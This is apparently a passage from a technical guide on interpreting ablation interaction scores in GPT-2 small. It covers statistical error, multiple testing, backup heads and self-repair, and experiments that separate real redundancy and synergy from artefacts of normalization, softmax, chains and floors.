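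Any cutoff that separates signal from rounding error in a compiled benchmark program would be useless on a trained model, because it would flag practically every head in GPT-2.

But *pairs* of components in these programs can have nonzero scores even when INT is zero. If one operation passes its result to another, ablating either one breaks the program, so the pair scores like an AND pair. INT is still zero because restoring the first operation's output lets the second recompute the right answer, so noising and denoising have the same effect. Compiled programs can therefore test whether a method detects chains, but they are a poor test of whether it distinguishes a chain from a backup or from curvature.

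### The standard error of a score

A score combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. If each run uses different prompts, the errors are independent and their variances add:

SE(score) = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

where s₁ to s₄ are the standard errors of the four averages. If these are equal, the score's standard error is twice that of each average, and the score is often much smaller than any of the averages.

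It is better to use the same prompts in all four runs and calculate a score for each prompt. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Anything that makes a prompt easy or hard in all four runs cancels. If the runs have equal variances and each pair of runs has correlation ρ across prompts, sharing prompts multiplies the variance of the score by 1 − ρ. For example, with 100 prompts per run and a standard deviation of 1.45 in each run, the standard error is 0.29 with separate prompts and 0.065 with shared prompts and a correlation of 0.95. Matching that with separate prompts would require 2,000 prompts per run.

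A published case shows a similar gain in precision. For the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report 95% margins of 0.15 for the joint damage and 0.14 and 0.08 for the single damages. If these errors were independent, the margin for the score would be 0.22. The margin calculated from the per-prompt scores is 0.08. Reducing the margin from 0.22 to 0.08 by adding prompts would take seven or eight times as many.

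Pairing doesn't always help. Aghilar and colleagues proved the exact condition for what they call diamond sampling, in which all four runs share the same randomly drawn context and replacement values. Call two runs neighbours if they differ in one component, and opposites if they differ in both. There are four pairs of neighbours and two pairs of opposites. Since neighbours have different signs in the score, whatever they have in common cancels, while whatever opposites have in common counts double. The variance of the paired score is

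(sum of the four variances) − 2 × (sum of the neighbours' covariances − sum of the opposites' covariances)

all divided by the number of draws. Pairing reduces the variance if the neighbours' covariances add up to more than the opposites'.

The condition held for all 45 pairs of the ten IOI heads, and diamond sampling reduced the variance by a factor of 108 to 9,807. These factors are too optimistic for most experiments. The variation came from drawing contexts at random from the table of 1,024 measured averages, so the factors measure the benefit of sharing a context, which a researcher who always leaves the rest of the network intact already has. On XOR, where opposite runs tend to move together, the condition failed and pairing raised the variance by about 16%.

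Under resampling, the runs should share replacement values as well as prompts. Component i should receive the same replacement in the joint ablation as in its single ablation. Components i and j can take their replacements from independently chosen source prompts, as long as each keeps its source across the runs.

The square-root formula also treats prompts as independent. A thousand IOI prompts built from 15 templates may behave more like 15 observations if the score depends mainly on the template. One solution is to resample whole templates with replacement, recalculate the average score each time, and use the standard deviation of those averages as the standard error.

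### Averages that hide opposite signs

If a pair scores +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, the same as an additive pair's, even though its two components interact on every prompt as strongly as an AND or OR pair. Using more prompts would estimate the average more precisely but would not reveal these interactions.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a component's effect is a random variable that depends on the prompt and its corrupted version. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt and found that the effects varied widely between prompts from the same distribution. They recommend bootstrap resampling (repeating the analysis on datasets redrawn from the original prompts) and reporting how stable the result is.

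We can recover some of this variation for interaction scores from the published margins of error, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated as 1.96 standard deviations divided by √1000. Backup head 11.2 has an average score of −0.596 with the name movers and a margin of 0.044, which implies a standard deviation of 0.71. If the scores were normally distributed, about one prompt in five would have a positive score.

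Head 10.10 is a more worrying case because it may well be a substitute for the name movers on some prompts and a complement on others. Its average score with them is +0.015, with a margin of 0.016, but the standard deviation is about 0.26, more than twice the head's average effect of 0.113 in the intact network. The near-zero average shows only that the two kinds of prompt balance out, so it doesn't establish that the head works independently of the name movers.

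This spread can come from the prompts or from the replacements, but not from measurement error, because the network gives the same four outputs every time, apart from rounding, when the prompt and replacement are fixed. A researcher can separate the two sources by trying several replacements for each prompt. A histogram of the per-prompt scores, or at least their quartiles and the share with each sign, would show whether an average near zero comes from many small scores or from large ones that cancel. If the scores form two clusters, the researcher can then check what distinguishes the prompts in each, such as the template or the order of the names.

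### Testing 10,296 pairs

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 144 × 143 ÷ 2 = 10,296 pairs. If no pair interacted and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 515 would appear significant by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same calculation for 60 tests, which produce three false positives on average, and compares two remedies.

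The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. With 10,296 pairs, a score has to be about 4.6 standard errors from zero to pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected *share* of false positives among the accepted results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most the chosen share times k ÷ 10,296. It then accepts the first k results. This suits a search for candidates that researchers will test again, since a few false positives do little harm. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different procedure to limit this share to 10% and reports 129 features.

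Both corrections deal only with chance. Few pairs of heads in a trained network are likely to have an interaction of exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly every pair would pass. All 44 pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested between S-inhibition heads and other groups have intervals that exclude zero, including the pair with a score of +0.004. Researchers should therefore also set a minimum size in advance, such as 5% of the intact logit difference.

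Picking the largest of many scores also exaggerates it. If 10,296 independent scores all had a true value of zero, the most extreme would still average about four standard errors from zero. Choosing pairs on one set of prompts and measuring them on another avoids this problem. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this for single heads in GPT-2 small, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence of four words. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and measured them on another 100, where ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average.

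### What to compare the score with

Even a replicated effect needs a comparison. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five, whose average was 0.051. No set in either group reached 0.412. Huang calculated the p-value as

p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is the number that did at least as well as the chosen one. Here that is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001. The added ones prevent a p-value of zero, which a finite number of draws can never justify.

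The test did not show what the five heads do. Huang also tested whether ablating them hurt copying more than arithmetic, compared with ablating random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and in a larger repetition it was 0.274. The heads, four of which are in the first two layers, matter for copying, but perhaps only because they matter for most tasks.

Random sets of the same size are a weak comparison for interaction scores. Most heads do very little on a given task, so two random heads will usually have a tiny score, and any pair of important heads will score higher. The limit on INT suggests matching the comparison sets on the single damages, the displacement and the layers, which can make scores large for reasons other than mechanism. Gong and colleagues did something similar to test whether backup heads respond to the name movers in particular. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads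 and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output, and depth. When the real name movers were ablated, a known backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time. When the matched sets were ablated, this happened 40% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A network-wide reaction to any damage of that size would have produced similar figures for both.

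*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same p-value formula but compares the result with the same analysis run on networks with randomised weights. This can reveal patterns that the method would find in any network. For interaction scores, the test may be too easy to pass. A random network can't do the task and has almost no performance to lose, so its scores would be small in logits whatever its architecture does. The comparison should at least use shares instead of raw scores.

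Comparisons of this kind don't check whether the code ablates the right component. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with those from correct ablation, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

### Interactions that no pair reveals

A score near zero with each member of a group doesn't rule out a strong interaction with the group. Backup head 11.2 has a score of −0.008 with name mover 9.9 alone, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.596 with all three name movers. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a component's effect when a set is ablated equals the sum of all the interactions between the component and members of that set. Three name movers give seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one among all four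 heads. The −0.596 could come from the pairs with 9.6 and 10.0, from the interactions among three or four heads, or from both.

In some networks every pair scores zero. If any one of three components is enough for the task, all four runs for a pair give 1 as long as the third component is intact. A search through all 10,296 pairs in the intact network would find no interactions, yet ablating all three components together would destroy the behaviour. Three-way XOR has the reverse problem, because its pairs score zero whenever the third input is missing.

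Testing every triple of heads is rarely practical. GPT-2 small has 487,344 of them, and a three-way interaction combines eight runs, so with separate prompts for each run its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a pair. Gong and colleagues avoid testing individual triples by comparing each head's effect before and after ablating a whole group. This takes two runs per head, however large the group is. The change in a head's effect is the sum of its interactions of every order with the group, so terms with opposite signs can still cancel. The researcher also has to know which group to ablate.

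## Testing for real redundancy

A negative interaction score in logit difference doesn't show that either component can do the job without the other, even if the score is large and replicates on new prompts. Several mechanisms can produce a negative score, and only some of them are redundancy.

### Five mechanisms with similar scores

The standard example is the dormant backup described earlier, which supplies 0.7 when a primary head that contributes 1 is ablated. Ablating the primary head causes a drop of 0.3, ablating the backup causes no drop, and ablating both causes a drop of 1.0, so the interaction score is 0.3 + 0 − 1.0 = −0.7.

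A suppressor can give the same score as real redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads its output and subtracts 0.7x. If x is 1, ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the suppression disappears too. Ablating the suppressor raises the logit by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 0.3, so the score is 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.7. Yet the suppressor can't replace the early component, because it only opposes that component's effect.

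Duplicate heads can also write to a later unit whose output is capped. If two heads each write 1 and the cap is 1, either head is enough and the interaction score is −1. The heads are redundant, but neither changes what it writes when the other is ablated.

The final normalization can also make independent heads look like substitutes, because it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Suppose two heads each write 3 units in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 4 and is at right angles to that direction. The stream's length is √(6² + 4²) = 7.21 with both heads and √(3² + 4²) = 5 with one. After division, the part pointing towards the answer is 6 ÷ 7.21 = 0.832 with both heads, 3 ÷ 5 = 0.600 with one and 0 with neither. The interaction score is 0.832 − 0.600 − 0.600 + 0 = −0.37. If we freeze the factor at 7.21 in all four runs,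 one head gives 3 ÷ 7.21 = 0.416, and the score is 0.832 − 0.416 − 0.416 + 0 = 0.

The softmax inside an attention head has a similar effect, because its weights must add up to 1. For example, suppose a later head looks at three positions. Components i and j each write the right answer at a different position, which raises that position's exponentiated attention score from 1 to 4. The third position has an exponentiated score of 2 and holds nothing useful. With both components intact, the head puts 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 of its weight on the answer. With one intact, it puts 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 there, and with neither, it puts 0 there because no position holds the answer. The interaction score is 0.80 − 0.57 − 0.57 + 0 = −0.34. Removing one component raises the weight on the other's position from 0.40 to 0.57, although the remaining component's output is the same. If we freeze the weights at 0.40, 0.40 and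 0.20, the interaction score is 0.

### From backup heads to self-repair

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. After knocking out all three name movers they had identified, they picked the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the output and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one prefers the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses, which in these sentences means copying the wrong name.

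Selecting heads by their influence after the knockout can pick out heads that had the same influence before it.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, but self-repair, in which later components change to partly compensate for an ablated one, can develop without it.

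McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They measured each later layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through any other layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

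They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the top answer, and do so less when the attention layers promoting that answer are ablated. In the middle layers, backup and reduced suppression together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The estimate of 0.7 that Heimersheim and Nanda quote for backups comes from this result, so part of it reflects reduced suppression. The proportions vary with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed less.

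Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. On single tokens, self-repair ranges from almost nothing to more than the head's whole contribution, in which case the ablation improves the prediction.

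They traced part of the repair to normalization. If S is the normalization factor before the ablation, S′ the factor after it and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect, then, for a head in the last layer with nothing after it that can respond,

change in logit = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × original logit + (S ÷ S′) × ΔDE

The first term boosts everything the other components wrote. In the two-head example, S ÷ S′ is 7.21 ÷ 5 = 1.442, so ablating one head changes the output by 0.442 × 0.832 − 1.442 × 0.416 = −0.232. The head's direct effect was 0.416, so normalization restored 0.184 of it.

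The factor usually shrinks because heads tend to write in directions that align with the rest of the stream. Among the 2% of tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, the factor shrank on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. In places they describe the figure as 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity.

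This 30% doesn't apply to the interaction score of a pair. Self-repair is measured for one head against all the other components, whose contributions are all boosted in the formula. Suppose the logit difference is 3.56, two heads in the last layer add 0.5 each, ablating either one raises S ÷ S′ to 1.02, and ablating both raises it to 1.04. Each head appears to be 12% repaired, but the interaction score is only 3.56 − 2 × 1.02 × 3.06 + 1.04 × 2.56 = −0.02, because most of the boost cancels. Normalization is more likely to explain the score when a researcher ablates large groups, or heads that make up much of the residual stream.

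Rushing and Nanda also studied suppression by single neurons in MLP layers. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 often made up for 10% or more of a head's direct effect, but the responsible neurons differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A score averaged over prompts could therefore be close to zero for every head–neuron pair even if neurons do a lot of the repair.

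### Conditional co-ablation

In conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues score each head u by how much its effect on the output grows once a primary set is out. Write z for the logits, with a subscript for whatever is ablated. Then

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

where S is the primary set, z₀ comes from the intact network, and E measures the size of a change d in the logits:

E(d) = Σ p(x) × (d(x) − d̄)²

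Here p(x) is the intact network's probability for token x, and d̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting d̄ removes any shift that all tokens share, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. E is averaged over prompts.

The case for applying this to the IOI circuit starts from three joint ablations. The intact logit difference on these prompts is 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
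|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the heads are close to additive. The excess comes from the interaction between the groups, whose score is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72. The backups have some effect even with the name movers intact, since ablating them alone lowers the model's margin for the right name by 0.30. Once the name movers are ablated, that effect is over three times as large (1.02). With all eleven heads ablated, the margin is still 1.27.

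Gong and colleagues also measured the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference, which show where the compensation comes from:

| Heads | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The documented backups gain 1.11 and the other 133 heads gain 1.16, so the backups supply slightly less than half of the compensation from attention heads. The other heads include the two negative name movers. One of these, 10.7, goes from harmful to helpful when the name movers are ablated, so some of the apparent repair probably comes from suppression ending.

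The main test was whether the growth score could pick out the eight documented backups from 141 candidates. Its recovery, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941. The best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's importance to the task from the intact network alone, reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the growth score's advantage comes from comparing effects before and after the removal. The score was less accurate at the top of its ranking, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

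The labels raise a problem of circularity because Wang and colleagues chose them by looking at the network after a knockout. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution, which is close to how Wang and colleagues found them, recovers the labeled heads at 0.971. To address the circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five heads using only measurements on the intact network, and the growth score recovered those at 0.983. But ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers also recovers the documented backups at 0.93, without any ablation. Recovering the right labels is therefore weak evidence that the heads do any repairing.

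The wrong-set controls are more convincing. Recovery fell to 0.40 with the matched random sets described earlier, and it was also lower with circuit heads that have other roles than with the name movers. Ablating the induction heads did far more damage than ablating the name movers (1.34 against 0.28), but recovery was only 0.36. Recovery was 0.69 with the S-inhibition heads, perhaps because the name movers work badly without them. Adding four unrelated heads to the real name movers lowered recovery to 0.74, but leaving out one or two name movers did no harm, so a researcher who is unsure which heads are primaries should start with a short list.

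Normalization doesn't explain the result either. Gong and colleagues recorded the normalization factors in the intact network and reused them in every ablated run. Recovery rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because rescaling had been adding noise to the ranking. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to a negative value.

They then tested whether the backups' *response* matters. With the name movers ablated, they froze the backups at their outputs from the intact network. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads by growth score lowered it by 0.90, and freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

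A large loss from freezing doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups, though. A frozen suppressor keeps suppressing an answer that the primary heads no longer promote, which also hurts performance. Freezing the eight heads with the largest change in direct contribution caused a loss of 1.62, and that set repeatedly included negative name mover 10.7.

Results beyond the documented backups are weaker. Gong and colleagues ablated four kinds of heads in turn, with three prompt formats each, and compared every remaining head's growth score with the loss from freezing that head on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only +0.123, and even for the name movers it was only +0.204. The score is much better at finding the documented backups than at predicting how much each head contributes to the repair.

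In eight other models, they also looked for the heads whose ablation would do the most additional damage after the main induction heads were ablated. Ablating the heads chosen by growth did on average 6.70 times as much damage as ablating random ones. A gradient method that uses only the intact network did about as well, at 6.86 times, so the advantage on IOI doesn't extend to this task.

### Backup heads that barely interact

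Vaidyanathan and colleagues found cross-interactions of at most 0.02 in size between the name movers and backup heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the experiments differ in nearly every choice that affects a score.

| | Gong and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation baseline | Zero | Output on a prompt with three unrelated names |
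| Backups tested | All eight as a group, and each head in the ranking | Each head separately |
| Measure | Logit difference for the group, squared change over all tokens for the ranking | Logit difference |
| Prompts | 96 sentences from one template, sampled four times | 1,000 sentences from Wang and colleagues' generator |

The difference in sets explains most of the discrepancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report scores with the name movers for seven of the eight backups, which sum to about −1.03. This sum isn't the group's own score, because it leaves out interactions among the backups, but it is larger in magnitude than the −0.72 under zero ablation. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for 83% of the sum. A group can therefore be a strong substitute for the name movers even when several of its members are not.

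The measures also differ. Less than 1% of each backup's effect, as the growth score measures it, lies in the direction that separates Mary from John. A head can rank high because its influence on other tokens grows, even if its influence on the choice between the two names stays the same.

The effect of the baseline is harder to judge. Gong and colleagues' recovery stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 under four different baselines, so zero ablation isn't responsible for their ranking. But we can't infer from this what each head's score in logit difference would be under zero ablation. Calculating those eight scores on both sets of prompts would settle the remaining disagreement.

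The network's architecture explains one of the near-zero scores. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no name mover feeds into either of these backups, and ablating the name movers can't change their outputs. If their effects grow, something later in the network must have changed. They can qualify as backups under Wang and colleagues' selection method even though the ablation can't activate them.

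### The tests in order

The wiring is the easiest thing to check. A component can respond to an ablation only if it comes later in the network, at a position that the change can reach. If neither component can respond to the other, that rules out both a dormant backup and a suppressor.

The next check is the sign and size of each single effect. If ablating a component in the intact network *improves* performance, the pair isn't a plain case of redundancy, and a suppressor is the most likely explanation. Damages near zero for both components suggest duplicates under a ceiling. Damages of 0.3 and 0 are consistent with a fully dormant backup, but real backups usually do some work in the intact network, so intermediate values don't rule much out.

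The freezing test then divides the score into two parts. Let Y be the logit difference, with 1 or 0 for whether the primary is intact. The partner's output is b when the primary is intact, b′ after the partner has responded to the primary's loss, and r when the partner is ablated. The score is

I = [Y(1, b) − Y(1, r)] − [Y(0, b′) − Y(0, r)]

Adding and subtracting Y(0, b) gives

I = [Y(1, b) − Y(1, r) − Y(0, b) + Y(0, r)] − [Y(0, b′) − Y(0, b)]

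The first bracket is the score with the partner's output frozen, and the second is the loss from freezing it. For the name movers and backups, the loss from freezing is 0.57, so the frozen score is −0.72 + 0.57 = −0.15. Roughly four fifths of the interaction comes from backups changing their outputs. The rest arises because the same outputs contribute more to the network's performance once the name movers are removed. This split is approximate because Gong and colleagues froze the backups only at the last position in the sentence.

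If freezing the partner's output doesn't change the interaction score, the partner's response isn't contributing to it, which rules out both a dormant backup and a suppressor. If the frozen score is zero, the later layers combine the two outputs additively, which rules out a ceiling, normalization and softmax as explanations. If the frozen score and the change due to freezing are both clearly non-zero, the researcher has two effects to explain.

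To explain the frozen score, we can freeze the normalization factors and the attention weights of later heads, one at a time and then together. The table shows the results for the five examples.

| Mechanism | Single damages | Joint damage | Score | Partner's output frozen | Normalization frozen | Attention weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0.3 and 0 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 or −0.7 |
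| Suppressor | 0.3 and −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 or −0.7 |
| Duplicates and a ceiling | 0 and 0 | 1.0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Normalization | 0.23 and 0.23 | 0.83 | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Attention softmax | 0.23 and 0.23 | 0.80 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0 |

The order of freezing matters because a backup may become active by attending to a different word. Freezing attention weights everywhere first would prevent this, and the researcher could mistake a real backup for a softmax effect. Freezing the partner's output first avoids this mistake. Any score that remains after freezing all three is due to some other nonlinearity, such as saturation in an MLP layer.

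If the partner responds, the researcher still has to show that it responds to the ablation of this particular primary. Repeating the freezing test with matched wrong sets can rule out a general reaction to damage, if the loss from freezing is much smaller for those sets. This experiment is still missing for the IOI circuit, because the published wrong-set controls test the ranking of the backups, not the loss from freezing them.

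A partner that responds specifically may still be doing a different job from the primary, with a similar effect on the logit difference. To test for this, we can take the partner's output from a matched prompt with the two names swapped and insert it into the network while the primary is ablated. The network's output should move towards the other name if the partner copies the name, but should change little if the partner only strengthens whatever answer the network already favours.

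Two results already give some evidence that the backups can do the name movers' job. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. Gong and colleagues found that backups attend from the last position to the right name with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. But both results describe the backups as a group, and Wang and colleagues' descriptions suggest that about half of the backups would do badly on the swap test.

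The last test is for further copies, because a negative score between two components doesn't mean there are no others. Wang and colleagues proposed removing the same heads from the full model and from the circuit, which is the model with all but 26 heads ablated, and comparing performance. If the circuit leaves out a duplicate, it will fail when the copy it includes is removed, while the full model still performs the task.

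"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the IOI circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their logit differences. The circuit passed when the removed heads were random sets or whole functional groups, but a search for the worst sets found one that left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Some heads outside the circuit may therefore be undocumented substitutes for the removed ones. Part of the gap could also come from components elsewhere in the model that are no longer suppressed.

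### Whether rescaling counts as redundancy

One could reasonably object that freezing normalization puts the network in a state that never occurs in use. In the example with two heads, either head alone keeps 72% of the output when normalization runs as usual, compared with 50% when its factor is frozen. Someone deciding which heads to prune would want the 72% figure, because that is how much of the output the pruned network will keep.

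For claims about mechanism, though, rescaling is a poor candidate for redundancy, because it doesn't depend on what the components do. If we replace one of the two heads in the example with a head that writes 12 units in an unrelated direction, and leave everything else unchanged, the output is 3 ÷ 13 = 0.23 with both heads, 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 with only the answer head and 0 without the answer head. The score is 0.23 − 0.60 − 0 + 0 = −0.37. Two heads that both write the answer get the same score, but here the new head can't substitute for the answer head because it doesn't write the answer.

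Unlike a real backup, rescaling also can't correct a wrong answer. Apart from a learned constant, the last normalization multiplies every logit difference by the same positive number, so it can widen or narrow the gap between Mary and John but can't change which name is ahead. Normalization earlier in the network is less limited because it changes the inputs to heads and MLP layers, which may then behave differently.

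Rushing and Nanda describe this form of repair as a side effect of ablation changing the size of the residual stream, and recommend freezing normalization or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing is the better check, because mean and resample ablation also shrank the normalization factor on most of the tokens they tested. It is useful to report both scores, because the unfrozen score applies to pruning and the frozen score applies to claims that either component can do the other's work.

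## Testing for real synergy

A positive interaction score in logit difference can mean that the network combines what two components provide. The score would also be positive if one component only passed a signal to the other, or if the first ablation had already destroyed the whole behaviour.

### Four structures with the same score

Suppose that components A and B each output 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. The rest of the network could use them in at least four ways:

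- In a joint gate, a later unit multiplies the two outputs, and the logit difference is 3 × A × B.
- In a serial chain, B copies A's output, and the logit difference is three times what B writes.
- With a floor, a later unit adds the two outputs but passes on only the part above 1, so the logit difference is 3 × max(0, A + B − 1).
- With a ceiling, a later unit passes on at most 1. The rest of the network writes 1, A adds its output and B subtracts its own, so the logit difference is 3 × min(1, 1 + A − B).

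| Run | Joint gate | Serial chain | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Only B intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Interaction score** | **+3** | **+3** | **+3** | **+3** |

The joint gate, the chain and the floor produce the same results in all four runs, so neither more prompts nor another output measure can distinguish them. The ceiling is easier to recognise. In that case A matters only because B opposes it, so ablating A alone destroys the behaviour and ablating B as well restores it.

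Heimersheim and Nanda describe a variant of the chain, amplification, in which A affects the output directly and B reads from A and boosts the result. Suppose A adds 1 to the logit difference and B adds twice A's output. The logit difference is then 3 with both intact, 1 with only B ablated, 0 with only A ablated and 0 with both ablated, so the score is +2.

### Whether a chain is synergy

In a chain, both components are necessary, but nothing is combined. Whether that counts as synergy depends on what the word is for.

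If synergy means that a task needs both components at once, a chain qualifies. Anyone pruning the network would have to keep both, just as with a joint gate. Aghilar and colleagues use the word this way for induction and S-inhibition heads, which they say cooperate to suppress competing tokens. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the same kind of pair a serial dependency.

If synergy means that two sources together provide something that neither provides alone, a copying chain doesn't qualify. Suppose A's output indicates whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", which is one bit, and B copies it. The two outputs together still contain only one bit, so in terms of information the components are redundant, even though their ablation score is that of a perfect AND pair. Counting chains as synergy would also make synergy very easy to produce, since ten relays in a row form 45 pairs with the maximum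 score even though they only copy the same bit.

However, real heads rarely just copy. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, an attention head feeds a later neuron, but the neuron also reads the word "Peace" at its own position. The head's output and that word jointly gate the neuron, and ablating only the head and the neuron would not reveal this. It seems best to report a chain as serial dependence, and to describe two inputs as combined only if each reaches the same unit by its own route.

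### Experiments that separate them

The table shows the results that further experiments would give for the joint gate, the chain and the floor. The entries are logit differences, except in the two rows of scores. In the corrupted run, A and B both output 0 unless restored.

| Experiment | Joint gate | Serial chain | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt only what B receives from A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate A, restore B's normal output | 0 | 3 | 0 |
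| Corrupted run, restore A alone | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, restore B alone | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, restore both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score when each ablation is half strength | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Score of B with an unrelated component that does equal damage | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Ablate B, double A's output | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first row is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace the IOI circuit. They run the network on a normal prompt but replace head A's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, only along the direct paths to a target, B. These paths may pass through MLP layers but not through other attention heads. They then recompute everything after B as usual. If the logit difference falls, B was using information from A. If it doesn't fall, that rules out only a direct link, because A could still affect B through a third head.

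Path patching also distinguishes a plain chain from amplification. In the amplification example, cutting the path from A to B leaves a logit difference of 1, and cutting the path from A to the output leaves 2. In a plain chain, A has no direct path to the output.

Restoring B's normal output while A is ablated measures how much of A's effect goes through B. If ablating A lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1 and restoring B's output brings it back to 2.5, three quarters of the effect goes through B. A stricter test restores only the part of B's input that came directly from A, because restoring B's whole output can also reverse changes that ablating A caused in B through other heads.

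If we denoise a pure chain, as in the compiled programs, restoring either component is enough, even though the ablation score is +3. A joint gate responds only when we restore both inputs. Many real chains fall between these two cases because the later component also needs something that is still corrupted. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring both the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron brings the answer back.

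Partial ablation can distinguish a joint gate from a floor because it may leave the logit difference above the floor. Path patching and denoising can't make this distinction. To ablate a component at half strength, we replace its output with the midpoint between that output and its usual replacement value. In the floor example, halving one output gives a logit difference of 1.5 and halving both gives 0, so the score is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0. In the joint gate, halving one output also gives 1.5, but halving both gives 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the score is +0.75. If f is the fraction removed from each output, the joint gate's score is 3f², while the floor's is zero up to f = 0.5. Smaller fractions avoid the floor more reliably but produce smaller scores, which are harder to measure.

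Both components have to be partially ablated to tell the gate from the floor. If we halve A but ablate B completely, the score is 3 − 1.5 − 0 + 0 = +1.5 for both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found straight lines when they moved six heads gradually towards their corrupted outputs, but a floor could also have produced those lines, because the bypass was either fully clean or fully corrupted in every run.

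Another check is to ablate a third component whose loss does as much damage as A's. If the behaviour has hit a floor, B should look unimportant after this ablation too. The third component must not belong to the same chain or gate as B, because B's effect would then depend on it even without a floor. A floor may also affect only one internal unit, and the check can then detect it only if the third component feeds that unit.

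The most direct test of whether the job needs B is to double A's output while B is ablated. More of A can replace B if the network adds their outputs, but no amount of A will help if it multiplies them. Doubled outputs may be far outside the range that later layers normally receive, so a failure to restore the behaviour is weaker evidence than a success.

### AND, OR and ADDER labels

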